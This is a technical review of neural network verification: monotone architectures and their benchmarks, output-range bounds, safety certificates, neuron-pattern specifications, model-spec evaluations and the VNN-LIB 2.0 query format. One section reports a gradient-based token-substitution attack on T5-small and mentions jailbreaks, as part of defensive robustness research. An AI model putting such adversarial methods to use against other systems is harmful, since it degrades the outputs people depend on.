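Researchers compare monotone designs on a few shared data sets. The table below also includes the best results from *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026). Kolmogorov-Arnold networks learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, and the monotonic version requires every curve to be increasing. The first three columns of the top row come from the certified networks of Liu and colleagues, and the other two from the counterexample-guided method of Sivaraman and colleagues. For designs tested in several versions, the table gives the best result. Lower is better in the blog comments and fuel economy columns, which show prediction errors.

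| Design | Reoffending (COMPAS) | Loan defaults | Blog comments | Fuel economy | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked or repaired after training | 68.8% | 65.2% | 0.158 | 8.81 | 86% |
| Min-max | 67.8% | 64.9% | 0.163 | 10.14 | 75% |
| Deep lattice | 67.9% | 65.1% | 0.161 | 13.34 | 86% |
| Mixed activations | 69.2% | 65.3% | 0.154 | 8.37 | 89% |
| Bounded slope plus linear term | 69.3% | 65.4% | 0.155 | 7.58 | 90% |
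| Smooth min-max | 69.5% | 65.5% | 0.154 | 7.51 | 91% |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 65.4% | 0.149 | 7.34 | 94% |
| Krasnov and colleagues | 69.6% | 65.5% | 0.154 | 6.7 | 90% |

MonoKAN, a 2025 network, has the best fuel economy result at 6.2. The network by Krasnov and colleagues, which is of the same general type, scored 6.7, but that result varied by 4.2 between test splits, so the difference is weak evidence that MonoKAN is better.

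On COMPAS and loan defaults, the newest designs are less than one percentage point better than the certified networks of 2020, but they are much easier to train because they need no solver or repeated attempts. They can also be very small. Runje and Shankaranarayana's network reached 65.3% accuracy on loan defaults with 177 parameters, whereas the certified network had 8,502.

The ranking of the designs is less certain than the table suggests. Runje and Shankaranarayana list a plain network with non-negative weights at 67.3% on COMPAS, while Sartor and colleagues report 69.3% for a version with sigmoids. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst designs in the COMPAS column. *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) found plain networks with positive weights inadequate on most of its data sets and min-max networks quite effective, which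 is nearly the opposite ranking.

None of these comparisons includes an unconstrained neural network, so they do not show how much accuracy a network loses by being monotone. Sivaraman and colleagues' ordinary heart disease network scored 85%, and most of the monotone designs score higher. Krasnov and colleagues compared their network with an unconstrained version of the same type on artificial monotone functions. With six inputs, the median squared error was 0.05 for the monotone network and 16,063 for the unconstrained one. But the correct outputs all lay between 0 and 1, so the unconstrained network had failed completely, and a standard ReLU network might have done far better.

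How much performance a network loses when it is constrained to be monotone seems to depend mainly on the data. If the correct outputs are monotone in the chosen inputs, the constraint excludes only functions that are wrong on some input. Correct outputs are not monotone across unrelated apps, which helps explain why the monotone malware detectors described earlier lost so much performance.

### Exact output ranges from two evaluations

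Monotonicity also makes other properties much easier to prove. Suppose a function increases in every input, and each input can vary between a lower and an upper limit. The function is smallest when every input is at its lower limit and largest when every input is at its upper limit, so evaluating it at these two points gives the exact ends of its output range. If the function decreases in some input, the developer swaps that input's limits.

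When both inputs to the network k range from 0 to 1, interval propagation bounds the first ReLU between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1.5, so it bounds k between −1.5 and 2. Because k is monotone, evaluating it at two corners gives its true range, from k(0, 0) = 0 to k(1, 1) = 0.5. Proving that k is monotone took a solver, but the proof applies to every box inside the square, so the developer needs to do it only once.

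Local robustness is almost trivial to verify for a network that is monotone in every input. Suppose k accepts an input when its output is above 0.2. It accepts (0.3, 0.3), where the output is 0.5. To test a radius of 0.1, the verifier evaluates only the lower corner, (0.2, 0.2), where the output is 0.4, so k accepts every input in the region. At a radius of 0.2, the lower corner is (0.1, 0.1), which k rejects because the output is exactly 0.2. The check is sound and complete apart from rounding, and it needs no branch and bound.

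The benefit is smaller when only some of the inputs are monotone, as in all five of the shared data sets. The verifier can fix the monotone inputs at their lower or upper limits, but it still has to search over the others.

In credit scoring, monotonicity is itself a requirement, because the bank objects to a score that falls as income rises. The robustness check uses monotone structure only to make robustness easy to prove, so a developer can build a network from monotone parts even if its output should rise in some places and fall in others.

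### A difference of two monotone networks

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build such networks as a difference f = P − Q, where P and Q are both increasing in every input. The result is mixed-monotone, and it may rise or fall. If a is the lower corner of a box and b the upper one, then

P(a) − Q(b) ≤ f(x) ≤ P(b) − Q(a) for every x in the box

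The lower bound combines the smallest value of P with the largest value of Q, and the upper bound combines the largest value of P with the smallest value of Q. The two bounds form an enclosure, a range certain to contain every output. Computing it takes one evaluation of P and Q at each corner, regardless of the number of inputs or layers.

The design hardly restricts what the network can compute. Krasnov and colleagues prove that every smooth function f on a box is the sum of an increasing and a decreasing function. This is because, if no slope of f is below −c, then f plus c times the sum of the inputs is increasing, and adding −c times the same sum, which is decreasing, gives back f. But a function has many such splits, and most of them give loose enclosures.

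Fingerhut and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| for x from 0 to 2. The function rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so its true range is 0 to 1.

| P(x) | Q(x) | Lower bound, P(0) − Q(2) | Upper bound, P(2) − Q(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2·max(x − 1, 0) | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Both splits give the same f. The enclosure's width is the total rise of P plus the total rise of Q. With P(x) = x, both parts rise between 1 and 2, and much of that growth cancels in f but still widens the enclosure. With P(x) = min(x, 1), only one part rises at a time, so none of the growth cancels.

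In this example, even the best split gives an enclosure twice as wide as the true range. P has to rise by at least the total amount f rises, and Q by at least the total amount f falls, so the width is at least the sum of all the rises and falls of f, which here is 1 + 1 = 2. Fingerhut and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for several inputs, and that some split always reaches it. The limit is a weakness for wavy functions. A function that goes up and down by 1 five times has a range of width 1, but every enclosure of this kind has a width of at least 10.

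Splitting the input box can tighten the enclosure. When P(x) = min(x, 1), splitting the box into the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 gives an enclosure of exactly 0 to 1 on each half, so the verifier recovers the true range. With P(x) = x, the enclosure on the second half is still −1 to 2.

Fingerhut and colleagues make training find a good split. They build P and Q with the mixed activations of Runje and Shankaranarayana, and train the network to minimise

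loss = squared prediction error + β · (width of the enclosure around the training example)

On a test function with one input, the enclosure was 1.82 times as wide as the range of sampled outputs when β was 0. When β was 0.05, it was 1.004 times as wide, and the predictions were no less accurate. A β of 1 made the network too flat, and accuracy fell.

They also compared methods for bounding the outputs of such networks on the one-input function. CROWN computes linear bounds of the kind robustness verifiers use, and α-CROWN takes extra time to tighten them. Widths in the table are divided by the width of the sampled range, so 1 would be ideal.

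| Method | Width, 4 layers | Width, 8 layers | Time, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner evaluation | 1.166 | 1.053 | 0.21 ms |
| Interval propagation | 1.166 | 1.053 | 2.35 ms |
| CROWN | 1.126 | 1.264 | 53.8 ms |
| α-CROWN | 1.002 | 1.002 | 4,330 ms |

Corner evaluation is about 20,600 times faster than α-CROWN on the deeper networks, and its bounds are only 5.1% looser. But interval propagation, one of the oldest and simplest methods, gives exactly the same enclosure. In a network with only non-negative weights, each lower bound depends only on earlier lower bounds and each upper bound only on earlier upper bounds, so propagating intervals amounts to evaluating the network at the two corners. The network's design and training are therefore a more important advance than corner evaluation, because they make a fast method accurate.

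Fingerhut and colleagues found that mixed-monotone networks were almost as accurate as unconstrained ones. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that a network explains. The mixed-monotone networks scored at most 0.011 lower, and mostly between 0.98 and 1.

The tests covered only small prediction tasks: artificial functions, a pendulum and a system of water tanks. They included no classifiers and no benchmarks from the verification competition. In one test with 100 inputs, the enclosure was only 1.17 times as wide as the sampled range, but only two of the inputs had a nonlinear effect. On two-layer networks with small boxes, the enclosures were 5.9 times too wide, far worse than an older method's. The approach looks promising for controllers and simulators with few inputs, but nobody yet knows whether it works for images.

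### Safety certificates for monotone systems

Corner evaluation can also prove properties of a system that changes over time. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies systems such as traffic networks, where the next state depends on the current state and an outside input. The goal is to prove that the system never enters an unsafe state.

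The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function B with a threshold δ that satisfies three conditions:

- B is at most δ at every initial state.
- B is above δ at every unsafe state.
- If B is at most δ at the present state, it is at most δ at the next one.

A system that satisfies these conditions starts below the threshold and can never cross it. Finding B and checking the third condition at every state are both hard when there are thousands of state variables.

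Alavi and colleagues make two assumptions that simplify both tasks. The system must be monotone, meaning that a higher state or input never leads to a lower next state. The unsafe set must be upper-closed, meaning that every state above an unsafe one is also unsafe. For example, adding cars to a road that is already too full doesn't make it safe. Under these assumptions, a safe system always has a certificate that is itself monotone. One such certificate B has a low value at every state the system can reach and at every state below one of those, and a high value everywhere else. If an unsafe state had a low value, some reachable state at or above it would also be unsafe, so the system would not be safe.

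We only need to check a monotone certificate at the corners of boxes. Suppose that every minute a water tank loses half its water and gains up to 1 metre. It starts with at most 1 metre and is unsafe at 3 metres or more. We can take B to be the water level, set δ to 2.5, and divide the levels into three boxes: 0 to 1, 1 to 3, and 3 upwards.

1. The highest initial level is 1, which is below 2.5.
2. The lowest unsafe level is 3, which is above 2.5.
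3. From the top of the lowest box, 1, the level can reach at most 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. From the top of the middle box, 3, it can reach at most 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Neither exceeds the threshold.
4. Every level in the highest box is already above the threshold, so the third condition does not apply there.

Two simulator runs with the greatest possible inflow, one from level 1 and one from level 3, therefore prove that the tank is safe at all times. The developer doesn't need to know the tank's equations.

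For larger systems, Alavi and colleagues train a monotone network to serve as B. The training loss adds up the violations of the corner conditions, so a loss of exactly zero is a proof. If training doesn't reach zero, the method divides the boxes further and tries again.

The largest example is a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators, with connections taken from a model of a power grid. The method took 787 seconds and 13,666 simulator samples, about one per state variable, to produce a certificate and a controller that keeps the system safe. By comparison, dividing each variable's range into just two parts would create 2^13,659 boxes. A traffic network with 1,000 states took 542 seconds and 151,001 samples. On both systems, one earlier method did not finish within 12 hours and another ran out of memory.

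The number of states is a poor measure of difficulty. A traffic example with two states needed 103,000 boxes when the certificate considered one step at a time. The larger examples used certificates that consider multiple steps together, up to 50,000 for the large traffic network. The test problems also suit the method unusually well. In each, a state is unsafe when any variable exceeds a common limit, so only the largest variable matters for safety, and the certificate network receives that value directly. Two standard monotone designs without this feature, a network with non-negative weights and a classical min-max network, produced no certificate within 12 hours on either of the two systems compared.

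The proof assumes that the system itself is monotone, which no choice of network architecture can guarantee. If opening a gate sometimes lowers the water level further down a canal, checking the corners of a box establishes nothing about the states inside it, and the proof is invalid even if the training loss is zero. Alavi and colleagues justify the assumption with physical knowledge. The proof also applies to the simulator, so it holds for the real system only if the simulator is accurate.

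*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026), by the same researchers, relaxes the assumption by requiring only the parts of the system to be monotone. The connections between them may reverse a direction, as with predators and prey, where more prey leads to more predators but more predators lead to fewer prey. Each part gets its own monotone certificate, and if the connections meet a separate condition, the certificates together prove the whole system safe. However, this proof uses a narrower definition of danger, in which the whole system counts as unsafe only when every part is in its own unsafe set. To rule out a failure in any single part, a developer would have to treat all states of the other parts as unsafe and repeat the proof for each part.

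## Specifying behaviour on images and text

Monotonicity suits credit scores and water tanks because income and water level have an obvious direction, which pixels and words lack. One possible requirement for images is that a clearer picture is never classified worse. The digit network tested by Christakis and colleagues sometimes violated this by classifying a blurred digit correctly but the sharp original incorrectly.

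Like monotonicity, the requirement compares two runs of the network, but it ranks pictures by what people see in them. Sharpening a picture raises some pixel values and lowers others, as when the values at a blurred edge go from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0 and 1. Neither picture is higher than the other at every pixel, so monotonicity in the pixels doesn't constrain how the network treats the two. A network that was monotone in the pixels would also read digits poorly, because if the score for 3 never fell as pixels got brighter, no picture would score higher as a 3 than a completely white one.

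Text has the same problem. Language models process tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has an arbitrary number in the model's vocabulary. Token 5,000 isn't more of anything than token 4,000. Adding the single word "not" can also reverse the meaning of a sentence.

A developer can sometimes create an order with a program. If a program can blur a picture x0, the developer can mix the two versions,

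x(s) = (1 − s)·x0 + s·blur(x0), for s from 0 to 1

and require that the lead of the correct digit's score over the others never grow with s. A verifier then has only one unknown. But the property covers one kind of blur applied to one known picture, and fog, glare and dirt on the lens would each need a program of their own.

### Patterns in the network's own neurons

A trained network has already turned pixels into something closer to meaning, so another option is to write the precondition on its neurons. Geng and colleagues proposed this after finding that regions around the MNIST training images covered none of the test images. Their activation pattern for a digit names some neurons that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the others free. They find it by counting:

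1. Run the network on every training image of the digit.
2. For each neuron, work out the share of these images on which it is active.
3. If the share is at least δ, the neuron must be active. If it is at most 1 − δ, the neuron must be inactive. Otherwise the pattern ignores it.

With δ = 1, the pattern includes only neurons that behaved the same way on every training image of the digit. Lowering δ adds neurons, so fewer images match the pattern, but those that do are more likely to show that digit. The table gives totals across all ten digits for the 10,000 test images.

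| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

A pattern found this way is only a guess until a verifier checks it. In the small network g, both ReLUs are active on the two accepted examples, (0.6, 0.2) and (1, 0), so the pattern for "accept" requires both to be active. But both are also active at (0.6, 0.5), where g = 0.1 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.3 and the network rejects. Larger networks have more neurons to choose from, so their patterns can be more specific.

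For the digit 1, with δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network labels every possible input that follows the pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, compared with 0% before. The digit 1 is the easiest, and the share across all ten digits is 78%. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits at this δ, but at δ = 1 they could construct such an input for every pair of digits.

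A specification can also combine a pattern with a radius. Geng and colleagues took seven images with known adversarial examples, mostly within a radius of 0.05, and required nearby inputs to also follow the pattern. The verifier then proved robustness for six of the seven at a radius of 0.3. The adversarial examples still exist, but the precondition excludes them because they break the pattern. A deployed system could check whether each new image follows the pattern and treat those that don't with suspicion.

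### Whether a network can supply its own specification

The pattern that Geng and colleagues verified defines what their network treats as a 1, although they suggest that it is, to some extent, a "machine-checkable definition of digit 1". They show a test image labelled 7 that follows the pattern for 1, and reply that such images look ambiguous to people too. That is a fair defence of the image, but it doesn't justify using patterns taken from a network as specifications. The pneumonia network described earlier had probably learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. A pattern for "low risk" taken from that network could well include patients with asthma, and a verifier could then correctly prove that the network always calls them low-risk, even though they are in danger.

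Such a pattern is hard to correct by hand because its conditions refer to neurons with no agreed meaning. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, a 2024 paper on finding smaller patterns, says that writing one by hand is impractical. A pattern is also specific to one set of weights, so a developer who retrains the network has to find a new one.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that infers specifications, whereas a verifier checks them. The user supplies a postcondition, such as "the network answers 5", and the tool looks for a precondition on the neurons of one layer. It records those neurons' values on many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict from them whether the postcondition holds. Each path through the tree that ends in a single answer becomes a rule.

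Two of their rules for an MNIST network show how much the choice of layer affects how informative a rule is and how hard it is to prove. The rule for 5 sets limits on ten neurons, one per digit, in what appears to be the network's last layer. It therefore requires little more than a high score for 5 and lower scores for most other digits. It was always right on test images, and Marabou proved it in 15 seconds. The rule for 2 uses an earlier layer and is more informative, but it covers only 18% of the relevant test images and was right about 95% of the time. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine wrong answers and timed out on the other three.

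Even the successful proof covers fewer inputs than the rule does, only those whose pixels and neuron values stay within the ranges seen in the training images that support the rule. If a proof fails, the tool shrinks the region, if necessary to a single known image, where the result is already certain.

The tool did badly on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images to captions. Gopinath and colleagues looked for rules that predict when CLIP correctly tells cars from trucks. They had 263,168 neuron values for each image but fewer than 500 images. The best rule for correct answers was right on 100% of the training images it covered and 67% of the test images. The reported percentages imply that CLIP was right on 100 test images and wrong on 49, so predicting that CLIP was always right would also have been correct 67% of the time.

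Activation rules seem more useful as steps in a proof than as specifications. Suppose engineers want to prove that A implies B, where A is a condition on an aircraft's situation and B is a condition on the network's advice. The tool can look for a rule R on a middle layer that implies B. A verifier then proves that A implies R on the first half of the network and that R implies B on the second half. People still choose A and B, so a mistake the network has learned can make the proof fail but can't change the property to be proved.

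### Requirements that name parts of a picture

People would rather write "the bird is classified correctly even if its beak is hidden" than a condition on neurons. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, built a system that turns such sentences into verification questions:

1. A language model extracts the object ("beak") and the operation ("hide").
2. An object detector draws a box around the beak in a given picture.
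3. The user approves or rejects the box.
4. A program writes a property that lets the pixels in the box change and requires the network's decision to stay the same.
5. An ordinary verifier checks the property.

The word "beak" therefore refers to a region of one picture and isn't linked to anything in the classifier, which may have no internal representation of a beak. The verifier proves local robustness over a set of inputs defined by the picture's content instead of a uniform radius. This is an improvement because the beak's position varies between photographs, so no fixed list of pixels could describe it.

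The proof holds for the user's sentence only if the sentence was translated correctly. The language models identified the object correctly in 85% to 98% of the requests about birds, but the detector's best setting found the right region in only 55% of cases. At least one of four settings found it in 83%. The user's approval is therefore essential, and somebody has to look at every picture. Elboher and colleagues' claim that their system sacrifices neither soundness nor completeness is true of the final query to the verifier, but not of the sentence the user typed.

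The translation can also change the requirement. The sentence about the beak requires a correct classification, but the property requires only that the classification stay the same. The bird classifier is right about 75% of the time. When it misidentifies a bird, it can satisfy the property by making the same mistake with the beak hidden.

Prophecy can tie concepts to the network itself. Users can replace the postcondition "the network answers 5" with a feature that people recognise, and the tool learns which neuron values accompany that feature. Because it learns this link from examples, the link may fail on new pictures, as the CLIP rules did.

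### Monotone layers in language models

For language, the natural counterpart of monotonicity is that a stronger statement should have a stronger effect. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) say, for example, that adding a safety instruction to a prompt should not make the response less cautious. They tried to encourage such behaviour through the model's design.

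Their model is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It represents each token by a list of numbers h and alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token's numbers separately. Cooper and colleagues constrain only the feed-forward layers, which compute

F(h) = h + B·m(A·h)

Here A is a fixed matrix that measures h along chosen directions, ideally meaningful ones such as severity or caution. The function m is a small network with non-negative weights, and the matrix B is chosen so that A·B is the identity. Multiplying by A gives

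A·F(h) = A·h + m(A·h)

If one list of numbers is at least as high as another in every chosen direction, the layer preserves that order, because neither term on the right can reverse it.

They applied this to T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, and trained it to summarise news articles. The feed-forward layers they replaced held about 40% of the parameters. The attack replaces up to five tokens of an article, using the model's gradients (the slopes of its error) to pick the most damaging ones. The attack succeeds if the model's error rises by more than 10%. A higher ROUGE-L score means that a summary more closely matches one written by a person.

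| Model | ROUGE-L | Successful attacks | Average rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5-small | 26.6 | 69% | 21.3% |
| Same further training, no constraint | 25.0 | 63% | 16.2% |
| Monotone feed-forward layers | 24.2 | 19% | 5.2% |

The middle row is the fairest comparison. The constraint lowered summary quality by less than one point and cut the attack success rate from 63% to 19%. This is a large effect, but narrower than the paper's discussion of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into unsafe answers) suggests. The attacks made summaries worse, and nobody tested whether the model became harder to trick into giving unsafe answers. Cooper and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to weaker gradients, which the attack relies on, so an attack that doesn't use gradients might succeed more often. They repeated the test with different random seeds, but on the same trained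 models, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

Making layers monotone does not make the model's output monotone in the meaning of the text. Cooper and colleagues state that they do not claim monotonicity for the whole transformer, because attention can still reverse an order. They consider this necessary, since a model has to handle "not". The guarantee for a layer also applies only when its two input vectors are already in the right order, and nothing ensures that "severe side effects" ranks above "side effects" in the chosen directions.

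It would also be hard to specify how prompts should be ordered. Adding information often rightly weakens a conclusion. "The patient's temperature is 40 °C" suggests a fever, but adding "but the thermometer is broken" should make a doctor less sure. The monotonicity requirement applies only to additions that support the conclusion, and recognising those takes the understanding of language that the specification was supposed to capture.

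### Monotonicity in preference training

Monotonicity has a different meaning in work on training language models from human preferences. People compare two responses to a prompt, and training adjusts the model to favour the one they preferred. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) examines whether adding a comparison that favours response y over response z makes the trained model more likely to produce y. A verifier can't check this from one finished network, because the property concerns how the model changes when its training data changes.

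Many common methods give each response a score and minimise a loss that depends on the difference. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the most popular, the loss for each comparison is

−log σ(s(y) − s(z)), where σ is the sigmoid function

The main result is that these methods are monotone in the difference s(y) − s(z). Suppose training has reached a strict minimum of the loss, and the developer adds the comparison "y is better than z" with a very small weight. Under mild conditions, this difference is at least as large at the new nearby minimum as it was before, so the probability of y relative to z does not fall.

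The probability of y itself can still fall. Suppose the model gives y a probability of 30% and z a probability of 20%. After training, these might be 27% and 9%. The ratio of y to z has risen from 1.5 to 3, as the theorem allows, but y is now less likely, and the lost probability has moved to other responses.

This can happen because the scores of the two responses depend on the same parameters. In a toy model with one parameter θ, let the preferred response y have score s(y) = θ and the rejected response z have score s(z) = 2θ. The difference s(y) − s(z) equals −θ, so training increases it by lowering θ. If θ falls from 1 to 0.5, the score of y falls from 1 to 0.5 and that of z from 2 to 1. Bareilles and colleagues observed similar behaviour in six Llama models with one to eight billion parameters. After a training step, the score of the preferred response sometimes fell and that of the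 rejected one sometimes rose.

They also derive a condition under which the preferred response's own score can't fall, but think it is highly unlikely to hold for language models, because it involves every possible response to a prompt. Even the guarantee for the difference doesn't cover every method. One variant pulls the difference towards 1, so a new comparison in favour of y can shrink a difference that was already above 1.

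### Behaviour described in prose

Developers of large language models mostly describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls such documents "AI constitutions". They contain some firm prohibitions. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that the Model Spec forbids sexual content involving minors in all cases. Much of the rest requires judgement. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, a commentary comparing the two documents, likens Anthropic's to a letter of advice to the model.

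Several studies have measured how well models follow these documents. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 20 test prompts for each statement in a developer's document, then tested whether the developer's model would rate its own responses as acceptable. Anthropic's models passed 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Google's figure is hard to interpret because its document was a set of 2022 rules for an older system called Sparrow. The prompts were also chosen to produce a mixture of good and bad responses, so the percentages don't show how often models break the rules in everyday use.

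OpenAI's own test, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, has 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The model should write one, because the developer's instruction takes priority. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader, although researchers checked the grading instructions against human labels. Guo and Wolfe caution that the prompts are simple and everyday, without tricks. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, scores particularly high on adherence to its constitution.

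A model may get a failing grade because the specification is flawed. One clause of the Model Spec requires the model to help prevent imminent harm, but also to offer only generic advice and a disclaimer. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR. The judges followed the clause's wording, even though its purpose is to prevent harm and CPR would do that.

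### Where the documents conflict

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched systematically for conflicts. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "business optimization" and "task adherence", and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. They then compared the responses of twelve models, which differed widely on more than 70,000 requests.

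Five of the models came from OpenAI and were supposed to follow the same Model Spec. All five violated it on 0.7% of the requests where they largely agreed, and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. When very different responses all fail, the document may leave no acceptable response. For example, under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions but also withhold dangerous information. If a request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm, answering may break one rule and refusing may break the other. The pattern suggests a problem in the document but doesn't prove one, since five models from one company may also share a fault.

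The judges disagreed as well. Zhang and colleagues had three models from different companies grade 5,000 responses using the full Model Spec. Each pair of judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses. Agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model being graded supplied one. One judge found no false statements in it, while another marked the omission itself as a breach of factual accuracy.

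More detailed wording helps but does not remove all disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, a 2026 study of how models label harmful conversations, replaced short definitions with long rules. Three leading models still disagreed 191 times, often over role-play involving real people or slurs quoted for educational purposes. The rules called for conservative labelling in doubtful cases, but the models differed in how conservative they were.

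### Why a verifier cannot use them, and why developers do

A verifier needs a precondition and a postcondition that are conditions on numbers, and "the user is in a dangerous situation" has no such form. A developer could instead attach a judge model to the language model and require the judge to approve the response to every possible prompt, which would be an exact property of the combined system. But a proof would establish only that this judge approves, and another judge would disagree with it on roughly three responses in ten. Such a proof is also far from feasible. The largest Llama model in the preference experiments has almost 60 times as many weights as the largest image classifier in the 2026 verification competition, and it generates a response one token at a time.

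A few clauses are nearly exact. A short program can count the haikus in a response, or check that a refusal is only one sentence long, as the Model Spec recommends. But such a program tests one response at a time, and somebody still has to decide which requests the model should refuse.

Critics object that prose leaves too much open. The Future of Life Institute (2025) argued in *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* that Anthropic's earlier constitution did not explicitly specify the intended behaviour, because it left the balancing of competing principles to the model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper that compares alignment with legal interpretation, asks what a developer has told a model by instructing it to be "just". It proposes adding human decisions on a wide range of cases, much as court rulings give meaning to a vague law. OpenAI's testers did something similar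 on a small scale by pairing each prompt with a short note on what would count as compliance. In theory the Model Spec alone should be enough to grade a response, but Guo and Wolfe found that these notes made grading more accurate.

The main argument for specifying behaviour in prose is its breadth. No existing list of formal properties covers how to answer a frightened user, a novelist and a chemist, and a developer who waited for one would have to release the model with no stated standard. Prose can also give the reason for a rule, which helps readers apply it to situations its writers did not foresee. People outside the company can read the written specification, object to it and, as Chan recommends, ask the developer to report how closely its models comply.

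Exact wording would not have prevented the CPR mistake. The aircraft engineers wrote their properties in numbers, and networks they considered fine still violated one of those properties.

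## Shared specification languages and training towards a stated property

Researchers can share a language for writing properties without sharing a property such as memory safety. The language is a notation that many tools can read, and its users still have to decide what to require. Neural network verification has had such a language, VNN-LIB, since the 2021 competition. Researchers use it for questions about both aircraft advice and noisy photographs, which otherwise have little in common.

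The language still influences what people verify, because a requirement that doesn't fit the notation takes extra work.

### What the first version could express

A VNN-LIB 1.0 file gives a lower and an upper bound for each network input, then bounds the outputs or compares them with one another. This is enough to express local robustness and the ACAS Xu properties.

The file describes a counterexample to the property. To check that a network still classifies an image of a 3 correctly after small changes, the file describes a nearby image for which some other digit scores at least as high. If the verifier shows that no such image exists, the property holds.

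VNN-LIB was long-winded because users had to bound every input separately. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a robustness question about a network with 792 inputs, which takes one line to write in mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

A more serious problem was that a file could refer to only one run of one network. Anyone who wanted to check monotonicity had to merge two copies of the network into a larger one. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to this workaround in *VNN-LIB 2.0* because the verifier can't reuse its results about one copy for the other, and because the merged network is not the one that the developer will deploy.

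Competition benchmarks contain similar workarounds. In the benchmark on taxiing aircraft, the permitted output depends on the input, so the proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the network's outputs. The power grid benchmark required sines and cosines, which the format lacked, so its proposers built them into the network.

Version 1.0 also had no official grammar. Each team wrote its own parser, and these parsers accepted slightly different syntax.

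### Monotonicity in version 2.0

Roy and colleagues published the foundations of version 2.0 in May 2026. The new version can describe several networks, or several runs of one network. The following query checks whether the small network g is increasing in x1. A line giving the format's version comes before it.

```
1   (declare-network g
2     (declare-input A real [2])
3     (declare-output U real [1]))
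4   (declare-network g_copy
5     (equal-to g)
6     (declare-input B real [2])
7     (declare-output V real [1]))
8   (assert (and (>= A[0] 0.0) (<= A[0] 1.0)))
9   (assert (and (>= A[1] 0.0) (<= A[1] 1.0)))
10  (assert (and (>= B[0] 0.0) (<= B[0] 1.0)))
11  (assert (== A[1] B[1]))
12  (assert (<= A[0] B[0]))
13  (assert (> U[0] V[0]))
```

- Line 1 introduces the network. Line 2 names its input A, a list of two numbers, and line 3 names its output U. Counting starts at zero, so A[0] is x1 and A[1] is x2.
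- Line 4 introduces a second run, and line 5 requires it to use the same network file. Lines 6 and 7 name its input B and its output V.
- Lines 8 to 10 keep the inputs between 0 and 1. B[1] needs no line of its own because of line 11.
- Line 11 holds x2 fixed.
- Line 12 makes x1 at least as high in the second run as in the first.
- Line 13 asks for a violation, in which the output is nevertheless lower in the second run.

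The query is satisfiable if some choice of A and B makes all the assertions true. Here A = (0, 0.6) and B = (0.6, 0.6) make them true, giving outputs of 0.1 and −0.5, so g is not increasing in x1. If no choice worked, the query would be unsatisfiable and g would have the property.

The last line is easy to reverse by mistake. If the author writes the desired condition, U[0] <= V[0], the query is satisfiable for every network, because A and B can be the same input. The verifier would then appear to refute monotonicity even for a monotonic network.

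With small changes, the specification can express other properties of pairs. Global robustness requires replacing lines 11 and 12 with limits on the differences between A and B. For equivalence, the two declarations refer to different networks, and the keyword "isomorphic-to" marks them as having the same structure but different weights. A specification can also name the numbers in a hidden layer and constrain them, as the activation patterns of Geng and colleagues require.

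The format still can't express some properties. Each query is a test of whether suitable inputs exist, so it can't state that every possible output arises from some input. The format also can't refer to a network's slopes. If it could, monotonicity could be stated using a single run, by requiring that the slope in x1 is never negative. Roy and colleagues have received a proposal to add this.

### Types and meaning

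The type "real" in the query permits the verifier to treat g as a function on exact numbers, although the deployed network will round. An author who doesn't want to allow this can instead write "float32", a common format for rounded numbers. In version 1.0, an author had no way to record this choice.

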